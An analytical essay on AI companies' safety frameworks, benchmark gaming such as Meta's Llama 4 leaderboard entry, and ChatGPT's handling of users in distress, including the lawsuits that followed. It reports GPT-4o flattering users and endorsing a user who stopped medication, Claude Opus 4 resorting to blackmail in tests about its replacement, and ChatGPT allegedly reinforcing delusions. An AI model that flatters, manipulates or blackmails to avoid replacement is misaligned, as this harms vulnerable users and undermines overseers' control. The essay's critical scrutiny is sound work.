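In both accounts, separate people are responsible for separate risks, but the accounts differ on whether those people still form a team. This matters because a biology specialist may be less likely to notice a danger that combines hacking with self-improvement, and because a separate team can more easily object to a launch. A head of safety who oversees all three areas could both notice combined dangers and object to a launch, if she has enough authority.

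The reorganisation reportedly came just weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, which is awkward for OpenAI. But nobody has shown that the reorganisation weakened the assessment of Astra, which OpenAI placed in a higher danger category than any previous model.

### How Google DeepMind and Meta treat rivals

Anthropic made its safety duties depend partly on other companies before OpenAI did, writing a similar exception in 2024. Google DeepMind and Meta each published a framework with its own approach in February 2025, two months before OpenAI added its clause.

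Google DeepMind described some of its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry. It argued that these protect society only if all the relevant companies adopt them, and that its own adoption might depend on whether others did. This is looser than OpenAI's clause, which requires OpenAI to identify a rival that has already acted recklessly, admit that it is lowering its own requirements, and keep them above the rival's level. Google DeepMind could hold off on adopting a safeguard because other companies had not yet adopted it.

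Meta put the comparison with competitors into its threshold. It promised to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, such as a biological attack, if it could not reduce the risk enough. If a rival had already released a model that enabled the same attack, Meta could argue that its own model did not do so uniquely and therefore had not crossed the threshold. Meta would then not need an exception to continue development.

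OpenAI acknowledged that Meta's framework had influenced its criteria for choosing categories. Unlike Meta, however, it decides whether a danger is new by comparing what people can do with frontier AI to what they could do with the tools of about 2021. Its threshold for help with known biological or chemical threats uses the same baseline, so a rival's new model cannot move that threshold, though it can affect which safeguards OpenAI applies.

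All of these provisions rest on the sound idea that a safeguard that stops nobody has drawbacks and no benefit, and that how much good it does depends partly on what other companies offer. But customers also look at what other companies offer, so a safeguard often seems pointless just when it is most expensive to keep. That makes it hard to tell whether a company is using a competitor clause sincerely or for convenience.

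A common rule would reduce the need for such clauses. OpenAI's leaders proposed a starting point for shared safety standards in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026. They also wrote that competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent power from concentrating. Shared standards could preserve those benefits while preventing companies from competing by cutting safeguards, but only if someone other than the competitors enforced them.

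### Outside scores for the frameworks

In December 2025 Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that promotes stricter risk management, published scores for the safety frameworks of 12 companies. Their 65 criteria, drawn from the practices of industries such as aviation and nuclear power, covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and assigns responsibility for them.

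The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best practice from the 12 frameworks on every criterion would have scored 52%. This helps answer the objection that the standard was impossibly high, because the 52% counts only practices that at least one company had already put in writing. Almost none of the companies stated in numbers how much risk they would accept.

Stelling and colleagues also found that companies generally failed to specify the level of ability at which they would pause development. This seems to conflict with METR's finding that most policies include conditions for halting development, probably because the two studies looked for different levels of detail. For example, OpenAI's 2025 framework contains a clear instruction to halt development but does not define the safeguards that would allow it to resume.

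The scores measure only companies' written policies, so a company could score well with a detailed policy that it ignored, or badly with a vague policy even if its staff were careful. Still, outsiders can hold a company to a commitment only if it is specific enough for them to tell when the company has broken it.

The Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, publishes an AI Safety Index that covers companies' conduct as well as their documents. The institute's staff gather public evidence and survey the companies, and a panel of independent experts then grades each company. In July 2026 the institute reported that companies had weakened their commitments to pause.

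The Institute organised the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month halt to the training of the most powerful models, and in 2025 it promoted a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. It would naturally treat the loss of a promise to pause as a step backward, whereas Anthropic argued that its old promise had become unworkable. The grades depend on such judgments, but Anthropic had clearly removed the promise from its policy by then, whatever one thinks of pauses.

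### A definition worth $100 billion

OpenAI was founded to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which its charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. For years, the company's agreements with Microsoft, its largest investor, gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's technology only until OpenAI achieved AGI, and its board would decide when that had happened.

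Both companies therefore had a stake in how AGI was defined. OpenAI could gain from declaring AGI early, which would free its most valuable technology from Microsoft's claims, while Microsoft would benefit from a later declaration. In December 2024 *The Information* reported that the two had agreed in 2023 to treat AGI as achieved once OpenAI had systems capable of earning about $100 billion in profits for its earliest investors.

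The test protected Microsoft from a declaration of AGI before Microsoft had earned a return, and profits are easier to verify than intelligence. But profits are a poor measure of what a system can do. A highly capable system would fail the test if OpenAI gave it away, and a much less capable one could pass if enough people paid for it. Under this definition, competition could also delay AGI by forcing OpenAI to cut its prices.

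In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. OpenAI no longer had the final say on whether it had reached AGI, although some payments and research rights still depended on that decision. Microsoft also secured rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any built after AGI. The companies changed the terms again in April 2026. OpenAI now shares revenue with Microsoft until 2030, up to a fixed total, however far its technology advances.

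## Benchmarks and leaderboards

Safety frameworks deal with a few extreme dangers. For everything else, customers and journalists often compare AI models by benchmark scores. To score something as broad as safety, a benchmark's designers choose which harms to count and write prompts that might elicit them. They also choose a grader, which may be a person or another AI model, and a way to combine the grades into one number.

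Even the last step in scoring a benchmark, averaging the results into one number, can decide which product looks safer. Suppose a benchmark consists of 900 requests for help with crimes and 100 messages about self-harm. Chatbot A gives harmful answers to 1% of the crime requests and 50% of the self-harm messages, while chatbot B gives them to 6% of each. A's overall failure rate is 5.9% and B's is 6%, so A looks slightly safer. If the benchmark had as many self-harm messages as crime requests, A's rate would be 25.5% and B's would still be 6%.

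### Who chose AILuminate's hazards

MLCommons, a non-profit whose board includes academics and large and small companies, runs a safety benchmark for chatbots called AILuminate. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) reports that anyone could join the working group that designed the benchmark, and that the group chose the hazards by consensus. Most members were researchers and engineers. The paper's main authors include academics and employees of Nvidia, Meta and Google DeepMind, and one of the three chairs worked at Google.

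The group settled on 12 hazards. Five involve physical harm: violence, sexual crimes, child sexual abuse, self-harm and weapons that kill indiscriminately. Another five are hate, defamation, privacy breaches, intellectual property infringement, and non-violent crimes such as fraud. The other two, sexual content and specialised advice, count as hazards only in some settings. Several of the 12, such as defamation and intellectual property infringement, are also legal risks for the companies.

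The benchmark leaves out social bias, wrong medical advice and any conversation longer than one prompt and one answer. It also has no category for chatbots that flatter users or encourage them to become dependent. Some gaps have practical explanations, since long conversations are harder to grade and a separate group was already working on a test for gender stereotypes, so the gaps are weak evidence that companies were protecting their products. But Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark never had a public comment period, when outsiders could have asked for other hazards to be included.

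The benchmark also leaves out expert attackers. In a related study, the company PRISM Eval refined its attacks automatically and raised their success rate from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. A chatbot with a good grade could still be easy for a determined person to misuse.

Graders check medical, legal, financial and election advice for a disclaimer but not for accuracy. A chatbot that recommends the wrong dose of a medicine can pass if it tells the user to ask a doctor, while one that gives the right dose without a disclaimer fails. Graders without medical training can apply this rule consistently, and companies can satisfy it easily because adding a sentence takes less work than making the advice correct.

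MLCommons grades a chatbot by having several AI models judge its answers to 12,000 secret prompts. It also keeps secret which models it uses as judges, so that developers can't train a chatbot to satisfy them. This makes cheating harder, but it also stops outsiders from checking the judges, whose mistakes appear to be the largest source of error in the scores.

A chatbot earns the top grade, "Excellent", if it gives harmful answers to no more than 0.1% of prompts, a standard that the systems of the time could not meet. For the other grades, MLCommons compares the chatbot with a reference model, the second-best scorer among a set of small, openly available models. A chatbot with no more than half the reference's failure rate is "Very Good", and one with up to one and a half times that rate is "Good". If the reference fails on 2% of prompts, a chatbot that fails on 2.9%, or about 350 of the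 12,000, is still "Good". A buyer can use the grade to compare products, but not to judge whether one is safe enough for a particular use.

MLCommons included Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in its first results because the public was most interested in them. Companies that sponsored the work could choose whether to appear, so a smaller sponsor that expected a bad grade could stay out.

### Meta's experimental model

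LMArena, a leaderboard also known as Chatbot Arena, measures which models people prefer. A user types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. LMArena turns the votes into scores much like chess ratings, so a win against a strong opponent counts for more.

Maverick, one of the Llama 4 models Meta launched in April 2025, quickly took second place on the LMArena leaderboard, according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025). Meta advertised the model's score of 1417 but credited it to an "experimental chat version", not the version people could download. Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, quoted LMArena's response that Meta should have made clear it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference".

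LMArena then released more than 2,000 of the model's contests. In these, the model gave longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, as The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported. The public version did worse in LMArena's testing than several older rivals, including GPT-4o.

*Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, from heise online, pointed out that LMArena's rules had not expressly forbidden customised models and that Meta had labelled this one experimental. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied that the company had trained its models on benchmark questions. But Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, as The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me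 what to do* reports. LeCun was leaving to start his own company and had other complaints about Meta, but his account fits what LMArena had already found.

The problem was that Meta advertised the score of a chatbot tuned to please voters alongside a different product. The tuning itself isn't necessarily wrong, since people may enjoy the chatbot's answers.

### Testing 27 versions and publishing one

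Meta had also tested many other versions. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) identified 27 private Meta models in LMArena contests collected between January and March 2025, in the run-up to Llama 4. It found another 16 on LMArena's leaderboard for vision models. Google had ten private models on the main leaderboard, and academic labs had none. A company could test many versions, release the one that scored best and leave the other scores unpublished.

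Testing several versions of a model and publishing only the best score raises the published score even if all the versions are equally good, because each score depends partly on which users happen to vote. Singh and colleagues demonstrated this by entering the same model twice under different names. One entry scored 1052 and the other 1069, each with a margin of error of about 21 points, and four other models ranked between them.

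A margin of 21 points implies that luck typically moves a score by about 11 points (one standard deviation). Suppose a company tests *N* versions that all deserve a score of 1200. The best score will average 1200 + 11*m*, where *m* is the expected maximum of *N* draws from a standard normal distribution. The value of *m* is 0 for one draw, 1.54 for ten and 2.00 for 27.

| Versions tested | Average best score | Chance that the best score is at least 20 points too high |
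|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1200 | 3% |
| 10 | 1217 | 30% |
| 27 | 1222 | 61% |

A model with a 22-point lead would be expected to win about 53% of its contests, a difference most users would hardly notice. But on a crowded leaderboard, 22 points could mean a gap of several places.

In practice a company's versions differ, so choosing the best also selects a model that voters really prefer. Singh and colleagues entered two versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, and nine other models ranked between them. They also simulated the effect of testing more versions, but the results in their paper are inconsistent. The gain is about 50 points for 20 versions in the main text, but about 100 points for ten in a summary.

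Private testing also gives a company more prompts from LMArena's users, which it can use for training. Singh and colleagues trained a small model on different mixtures of data. When 70% of the data came from the leaderboard, the model's win rate on a test based on LMArena prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its score on a general knowledge test fell slightly. LMArena objected that the win rate came from 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so it did not show how much the model would gain with real voters.

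### LMArena's reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* also dismissed the 100-point figure, because the simulation behind it used an arbitrary spread of scores. LMArena estimates that testing 50 versions adds only about 11 points after 3,000 votes. The two sides are closer than they sound, because four times as many votes would halve the effect of luck, and the formula above would then give about 12 points for 50 versions.

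Votes cast after a model's release are free of this bias, so the inflation shrinks as they arrive. But a launch gets most of its publicity in the first few days, when the score still rests mainly on earlier votes. If a model's maker had tested more than ten versions at once, LMArena promised to mark the model's score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes.

LMArena denied favouring large companies. It said that any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for, and that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024. It had also said that companies could not simply report their highest test score, because it published a score only for the model a company released. Willison objected that a company can choose to release whichever model scored highest.

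Both sides had an interest in the outcome, since several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its reputation. Singh and colleagues could not see the scores of Meta's private models, so they could not tell how much of Maverick's 1417 was luck. But luck on the scale shown in the table could hardly explain a drop from second place to below several older models, so the customisation probably mattered much more.

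### When a more capable model looks safer

A company can also appear to make progress on safety when it has only built a more capable model. Richard Ren and colleagues called this "safetywashing" in a 2024 paper of that name. They collected dozens of models' scores on standard tests of abilities such as reasoning, knowledge and mathematics, and used principal component analysis, a statistical method, to combine each model's results into one ability score. They then measured how closely the models' scores on each safety benchmark tracked their ability scores.

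Scores on many safety benchmarks were strongly linked to models' general capability. More capable models generally did better on TruthfulQA, for example, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. The link was much weaker for some tests of social bias and of resistance to jailbreaks. On a test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons, more capable models looked more dangerous because they knew more.

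A safety benchmark that tracks general ability can still measure something useful, since a model that repeats fewer falsehoods is safer to rely on. But companies already make their models more capable to sell them, so a better score on such a benchmark is poor evidence of extra work on safety. Ren and colleagues proposed that designers report how closely a new safety benchmark tracks ability, so that readers can tell progress on safety from progress in ability.

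Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found several weaknesses. About 81% tested only for risks their designers had defined in advance, and 79% relied mainly on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harms, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for their severity scale.

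Yu and colleagues also showed why a failure rate can be a poor guide to how often users see harmful answers. On one benchmark, an older Anthropic model, Claude 3 Haiku, failed to refuse 5% of hateful requests and 15% of sexual ones. In a large collection of real chatbot conversations, sexual requests were about 42 times as common as hateful ones. Multiplying the failure rates by these frequencies gives about 7 failures involving hate and 900 involving sexual content per 100,000 requests. The paper prints a lower figure for sexual content, which is inconsistent with its own inputs.

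Some designers of safety benchmarks also doubt them. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five designers for *Between Rigor and Reality*. Those who worked in industry said they did not use published benchmarks in their own safety evaluations. One thought companies often developed and publicised safety benchmarks as part of a "PR campaign". Only one of the five regularly updated a benchmark after publishing it, and some didn't know whether anyone used theirs. Five people, recruited mainly through the researchers' contacts, cannot represent the field. But if their experience is common, companies advertise scores on tests they don't use in their own safety evaluations.

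### Who paid for FrontierMath

In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research organisation, introduced FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems that could take specialists hours or days to solve. Leading models solved less than 2% of them. The next month, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25%. Epoch AI then disclosed, in a revised version of its paper, that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. It later emerged that OpenAI also had access to many of the problems and their solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role.

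Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, admitted in January 2025 that the organisation should have been more open. He said its contract had barred it from revealing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch, and that it should have pushed harder for the right to tell contributors. He also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems, and that Epoch AI was holding some back to check OpenAI's results independently.

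No public evidence shows that OpenAI broke this agreement. But a company can benefit from having the answers without training on them. It could use them to choose between versions of a model or to decide when a model was ready to announce.

In April 2025 Epoch AI tested the public version of o3 on FrontierMath and reported a score of about 10%, compared with the 25% OpenAI had reported. OpenAI had tested a different version of o3 with more computing power, and Epoch AI had since updated the set of problems, so the lower score does not show that OpenAI cheated. FrontierMath measures ability, not safety. The main fault was the late disclosure of OpenAI's role. Readers who first saw the 25% score could not take that role into account, and mathematicians who might have refused to help OpenAI had no chance to do so.

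### The same model under different settings

Even when the questions are fixed, testers must decide how to present them, which software to run the model in and how to grade the answers. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six leading models on four safety benchmarks in several set-ups and scored more than 60,000 answers. The main study followed a plan registered in advance.

In a smaller follow-up, Gringras compared multiple-choice questions with the same questions in open-ended form. Scores typically differed by about 5 to 20 percentage points between the two formats. One model scored 90% on a test of social bias with the answer options and 99% without them. An AI model graded the open-ended answers, while a simpler program scored the multiple-choice ones, so the gaps reflect differences in both format and grading, not a change in the model.

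Companies also build products that split a task into parts, send each part to a copy of the model and combine the answers. This arrangement lowered safety scores by an average of 7.3 points, partly because most of the copies never received the answer options. Two other arrangements lowered scores by less than one point on average.

The averages hid large differences between models. On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, splitting the task lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 17 points and raised Llama 4's by 19. Each company could therefore truthfully report results from the set-up that favoured its own model. Identifying refusals by keyword search, instead of having an AI model read the answers, would also have changed four of Gringras's five exploratory findings, reversing some of them.

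Gringras built the testing software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, which was also one of the models tested. Gringras discloses this and reports that the average effect of splitting tasks remained when that model's results were excluded.

Companies that publish comparisons also decide which rivals to include and how to test them, much as makers of antipsychotics chose the doses of their competitors' drugs. *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (Leech, Vazquez and colleagues, 2024) gives several examples. When Anthropic launched Claude 3, it compared the model with OpenAI's GPT-4 even though the stronger GPT-4 Turbo was available. A footnote mentioned the higher scores reported for GPT-4 Turbo. Google gave its Gemini model 32 attempts at each problem in a mathematics test and counted the most common answer, but compared the result with an OpenAI score based on one attempt per problem.

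The choice of testing software can change a model's score even when the questions stay the same. An early Llama model scored about 30% lower on a widely used knowledge test in one program than in two others, because of tiny differences in how the programs formatted the prompts. Leech and colleagues list 44 practices that can distort results, many of which can happen by accident. Their examples don't establish how often such distortions happen.

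### What companies can contribute

Good safety benchmarks would be hard to build without the companies. They have records of how people use their products, which outsiders mostly lack, and they employ many of the people who know how models fail. The industry evaluators whom Li and colleagues interviewed drew on user logs, feedback and staged attacks, and kept changing their tests as they learned more. Those tests may well be better than the published ones, but companies rarely share them. Ghosh and colleagues argue that the AILuminate benchmark needed more resources and longer-term support than academia alone could provide.

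Some companies publish results that embarrass them. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that o3 gave false answers to 33% of questions in a test about people, roughly twice the rate of its older model o1. The next month Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 had resorted to blackmail in 84% of trials of a fictional scenario in which engineers planned to replace it. Outsiders might not have found either result before launch. But both companies chose what to publish, so readers can't tell what they left out.

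Commercial rivalry can also expose problems that neutral researchers would miss. Cohere's researchers became suspicious of LMArena after noticing that a model they had entered appeared in fewer contests than its competitors. When they asked why, they learned that some companies were privately testing several versions of their models at once.

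## ChatGPT, user approval and people in distress

A chatbot's maker wants to know whether customers like it, as well as how it scores on benchmarks. OpenAI tracks how often ChatGPT users press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which of two answers they prefer, and how they use the product. In August 2025 it said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people had done what they came to do. It also said it tracked whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that they found ChatGPT useful.

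These are sensible measures of helpfulness for most requests. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula finds out within a minute whether it works. But a man who wrongly believes that strangers are following him may prefer a chatbot that agrees, and may come back to it every day.

### The GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people and endorsed bad decisions. In one widely shared exchange, it congratulated a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

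OpenAI soon published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which attributed the flattery to too much weight on short-term feedback. On May 2 it published a fuller one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), and admitted that some of its expert testers had been uneasy before the release.

The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial when tested alone. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra training signal. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened its main training signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

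Before its release, the update did well in automated tests and in an A/B test, in which a small group of users tried it. OpenAI also ran safety tests that could block a launch. These covered answers about suicide and health but focused mainly on malicious users, and none measured sycophancy. Some testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because the users who tried it had liked it, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

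*The New York Times* reported in November 2025 that staff had found the new version too eager to validate users and keep them talking, and that it had won the A/B test because people were more likely to return to it daily. The warning OpenAI described was less specific. The company says testers had not been explicitly asked to look for sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style.

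In March 2025, OpenAI had already published research with the MIT Media Lab which found that people who used ChatGPT more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. But OpenAI had not yet added emotional reliance to its pre-launch checks, and ten days before the update it had stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk.

Neither explanation suggests that anyone meant to build a model that flatters users. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and promised to let behaviour problems block a launch even when user tests looked good. It has also had to resist pressure from its customers. When it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, many users protested that they missed the model's warmth, and OpenAI quickly restored it for paying subscribers. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026.

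### How approval can reward flattery

During reinforcement learning, OpenAI combines several ratings of each answer, including whether it is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. Training makes higher-rated answers more likely, so the weight on each rating affects what the model learns.

Suppose a user plans to put all his savings into a weak business idea. A candid answer would score 0.90 for quality and get a thumbs-up from 60% of such users. A flattering answer would score 0.75 for quality and get a thumbs-up from 80%. The total score is a weighted average of quality and approval:

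| Weight on approval | Candid answer | Flattering answer | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.84 | 0.76 | Candour |
| 40% | 0.78 | 0.77 | Candour |
| 60% | 0.72 | 0.78 | Flattery |

The flattering answer starts to win when user feedback has a weight of about 43%. Below that, the company could increase the weight with little effect on which answer wins, but just above it, training starts to favour flattery across thousands of similar conversations. The real weights are not public, and a real system has many more ratings, but this is how a modest change could noticeably shift a model's personality.

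People tend to reward flattery. In 2025 Myra Cheng and colleagues reported experiments in which participants discussed personal conflicts with AI models. Participants rated flattering answers as better and were more willing to reuse the models that gave them, but these answers also left them more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends.

An A/B test can also miss serious harm to a small group. If 100,000 people try an update and 0.15% of them are suicidal, that is 150 people. Even if all 150 became dissatisfied, overall satisfaction would fall by at most 0.15 percentage points, and a half-point rise among everyone else would more than offset that. Some of the 150 might also press thumbs-up because they liked an answer that was bad for them.

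### More than a million people a week

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated how many of its users show signs of serious distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave the percentages, and Platformer, a technology newsletter, converted them into numbers of people, based on 800 million weekly users:

| Sign | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
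|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The groups overlap, so their figures cannot be added together. The suicide figure for messages also covers more kinds of content than the one for users, because it includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan.

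OpenAI defined these categories. Its staff mapped the possible harms and wrote guides, which the company calls taxonomies, describing what each kind of conversation looks like and how ChatGPT should respond. It then asked outside clinicians to review the guides. More than 170 clinicians from a network the company had assembled helped by writing ideal answers, rating responses or giving advice. The clinicians confirmed OpenAI's choice to begin with psychosis and mania, which the company considered relatively common and severe emergencies. OpenAI reasoned that its suicide work already covered the most acute form of depression. Eating disorders, for example, have no category of their own in the published figures.

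It is especially hard to decide what counts as emotional reliance. OpenAI looks for signs of exclusive attachment to ChatGPT at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. A widower who talks to ChatGPT every evening might be avoiding his friends or have none left. His messages may not show which, and a company that profits from regular use has an interest in how its staff classify him.

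Rare conditions are also difficult to count. Suppose 0.02% of users, or 160,000 people, show signs of psychosis or mania, and a detector finds all of them. If it also wrongly flags 0.05% of everyone else, it adds about 400,000 people, and the estimate rises to 0.07%. OpenAI acknowledged that it had to accept some false alarms to catch enough real cases, but it published no error rates with the estimates. Its detectors could also miss people who hide their distress, so the true numbers could be higher or lower.

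The estimates do not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. Nearly a quarter of Americans have a mental illness in a given year, as Platformer noted, and some would be in crisis whether or not they used a chatbot. Researchers would need to follow users over time or compare them with similar non-users to tell whether ChatGPT worsens people's mental health.

Newer rates are hard to find. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published in February, reported more than 900 million weekly users but no new percentages. If the old rates still held, more than 1.3 million people a week would show signs of suicidal planning. OpenAI had warned the previous October that changes in its methods might make later figures hard to compare with the first ones.

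### Measuring the improvement

OpenAI published the estimates alongside good news. It said a new version of GPT-5, its main model at the time, gave 65% to 80% fewer answers that fell short of its standards. It had three kinds of evidence:

| | Real conversations, compared with August's GPT-5 | Clinicians' ratings, compared with GPT-4o | Automated test, August to October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 65% fewer poor answers | 39% fewer | 27% to 92% acceptable |
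| Suicide and self-harm | 65% fewer | 52% fewer | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% fewer | 42% fewer | 50% to 97% |

The headline used the estimates from real conversations, which were much more favourable than the clinicians' ratings. The two are not directly comparable, because the clinicians rated answers to deliberately difficult conversations and compared the new model with a different older model. But the ratings are the only one of the three measures that OpenAI described as the judgment of independent clinicians. The clinicians agreed with each other on 71% to 77% of answers. Two raters who each called half of the answers acceptable at random would agree 50% of the time, so this level of agreement is respectable, but the clinicians still disagreed often.

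The jump from 27% to 92% looks so large partly because of how OpenAI built the test. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company chose cases its existing models handled badly, which lowered their starting scores. This is a sensible way to check whether OpenAI has fixed known faults, but a poor way to compare two models overall, because the new model may have weaknesses the test does not cover. OpenAI also used its taxonomies both to train the new model and to grade it, which probably gave that model an advantage.

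Tests that existed before the update give a fairer comparison, although OpenAI had made those difficult too. The failure rate fell from 12.6% to 6.7% on conversations about the intent to self-harm, and from 19.5% to 11% on requests for instructions. Both are reductions of a little under half, which is a large improvement but well below the headline figure.

Outsiders could send ChatGPT their own test messages, but they could not check how many users were in distress or how often it answered them badly. OpenAI did not release the conversations or the full taxonomies with the results, and it gave no earlier rates of distress for comparison. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised the lack of earlier rates in *The New York Times* the next day, in an article that Raicu, an internet ethicist at Santa Clara University, discusses. The trend in those rates mattered commercially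 because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said two weeks earlier that the company had mitigated the serious mental health problems and could therefore relax some of ChatGPT's restrictions.

In an earlier test, however, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sent 120 prompts about suicide, eating disorders and drugs to both GPT-5 and GPT-4o, and judged 63 of GPT-5's answers harmful and 52 of GPT-4o's. OpenAI replied that the group had not used ChatGPT itself, which has extra safeguards, and had run the test before the October update. Both objections are fair, and chance could explain the gap between the models. The test therefore cannot refute OpenAI's claims about the updated version, but it provides no evidence that the original GPT-5 was safer than GPT-4o.

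### Engagement and the rules on self-harm

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. The original complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI*, included claims of defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death. The family alleged that OpenAI could block users who asked for copyrighted material but chose not to do the same in conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*.

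In October 2025 the family added an allegation that OpenAI had twice weakened its rules to keep people talking. They said ChatGPT was once supposed to refuse to discuss self-harm. In May 2024 OpenAI instead told its models not to "change or quit the conversation" when someone raised the subject. In February 2025, according to the family, OpenAI removed suicide from its list of forbidden topics and told the models to take care in risky situations.

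OpenAI publishes these rules, so the main dispute is over its reasons for them and the effect they have. In the 2024 version, OpenAI also told the models to encourage people to seek support and to give them crisis resources. There is a good clinical argument for this approach, which is that a suicidal person who is flatly refused may feel rejected and tell nobody else. Volunteers on crisis lines stay on the phone for the same reason. But the argument holds only if the chatbot keeps responding well. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, which the new rule made more likely.

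OpenAI replied to the lawsuit in November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's position that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and had not caused his death. OpenAI also said that he had told the chatbot about years of earlier suicidal thoughts and had broken the company's terms of use. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing" and said Adam had used ChatGPT in the way its makers had programmed it to act, as Metz reported for Bloomberg. The number of times ChatGPT directed Adam to help does not settle the case on its own, because a chatbot could do that and still make things worse in other messages.

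Most evidence about OpenAI's commercial goals comes from internal papers. According to The Decoder, a strategy document from January 2025 described "interactions with real people" as competition for ChatGPT. The phrase may be less sinister than it sounds, because planners often list everything a customer might do instead of using their product. But it shows that someone at the company thought ChatGPT might replace time with friends, which is close to how OpenAI later defined unhealthy reliance.

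*The New York Times* also reported an internal message from October 2025 in which Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. This is good evidence that safety and growth conflicted. But it does not show that OpenAI relaxed a safeguard to meet the target, and the message came long after the rule changes in the Raine case.

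### From one lawsuit to dozens

In February 2026, a California court combined twelve similar cases into one proceeding (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about how to harm themselves. By July there were about two dozen cases, and lawyers told the judge to expect at least 50 (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). The total was 33 on December 1 (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026).

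A central question in these cases is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. The maker of a defective product can be liable even if it was careful. The Raines argue that ChatGPT failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) discusses this standard test for product defects. OpenAI says ChatGPT is a service. If the court agrees, the families would generally have to prove that the company was careless. Courts often treat normal industry practice as evidence of reasonable care, and the leading AI companies have largely set that practice in their industry.

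In April, a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a separate suit over two deaths. The state cases would not resolve all of the federal suit's claims, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The ruling did not decide whether ChatGPT was at fault. People have continued to file new suits, including one over an alleged murder plot in North Carolina. The plaintiff claims that ChatGPT fuelled a woman's delusions about her husband and that OpenAI puts engagement before safety, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*.

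Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on October 14. The states mainly claim that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were not. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), they also cite sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company manipulates users and builds dependency. Claims about misleading the public may be easier to prove than claims about a death, because a state usually doesn't have to show exactly how a chatbot's words affected one person.

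OpenAI has asked people to reserve judgment, saying that initial filings often leave out much of what happened. This is reasonable because a complaint gives only one side and a chat history may contain thousands of messages. If the cases reach trial, the lawyers may obtain evidence that researchers have lacked, including internal test results and messages about why OpenAI changed its rules.

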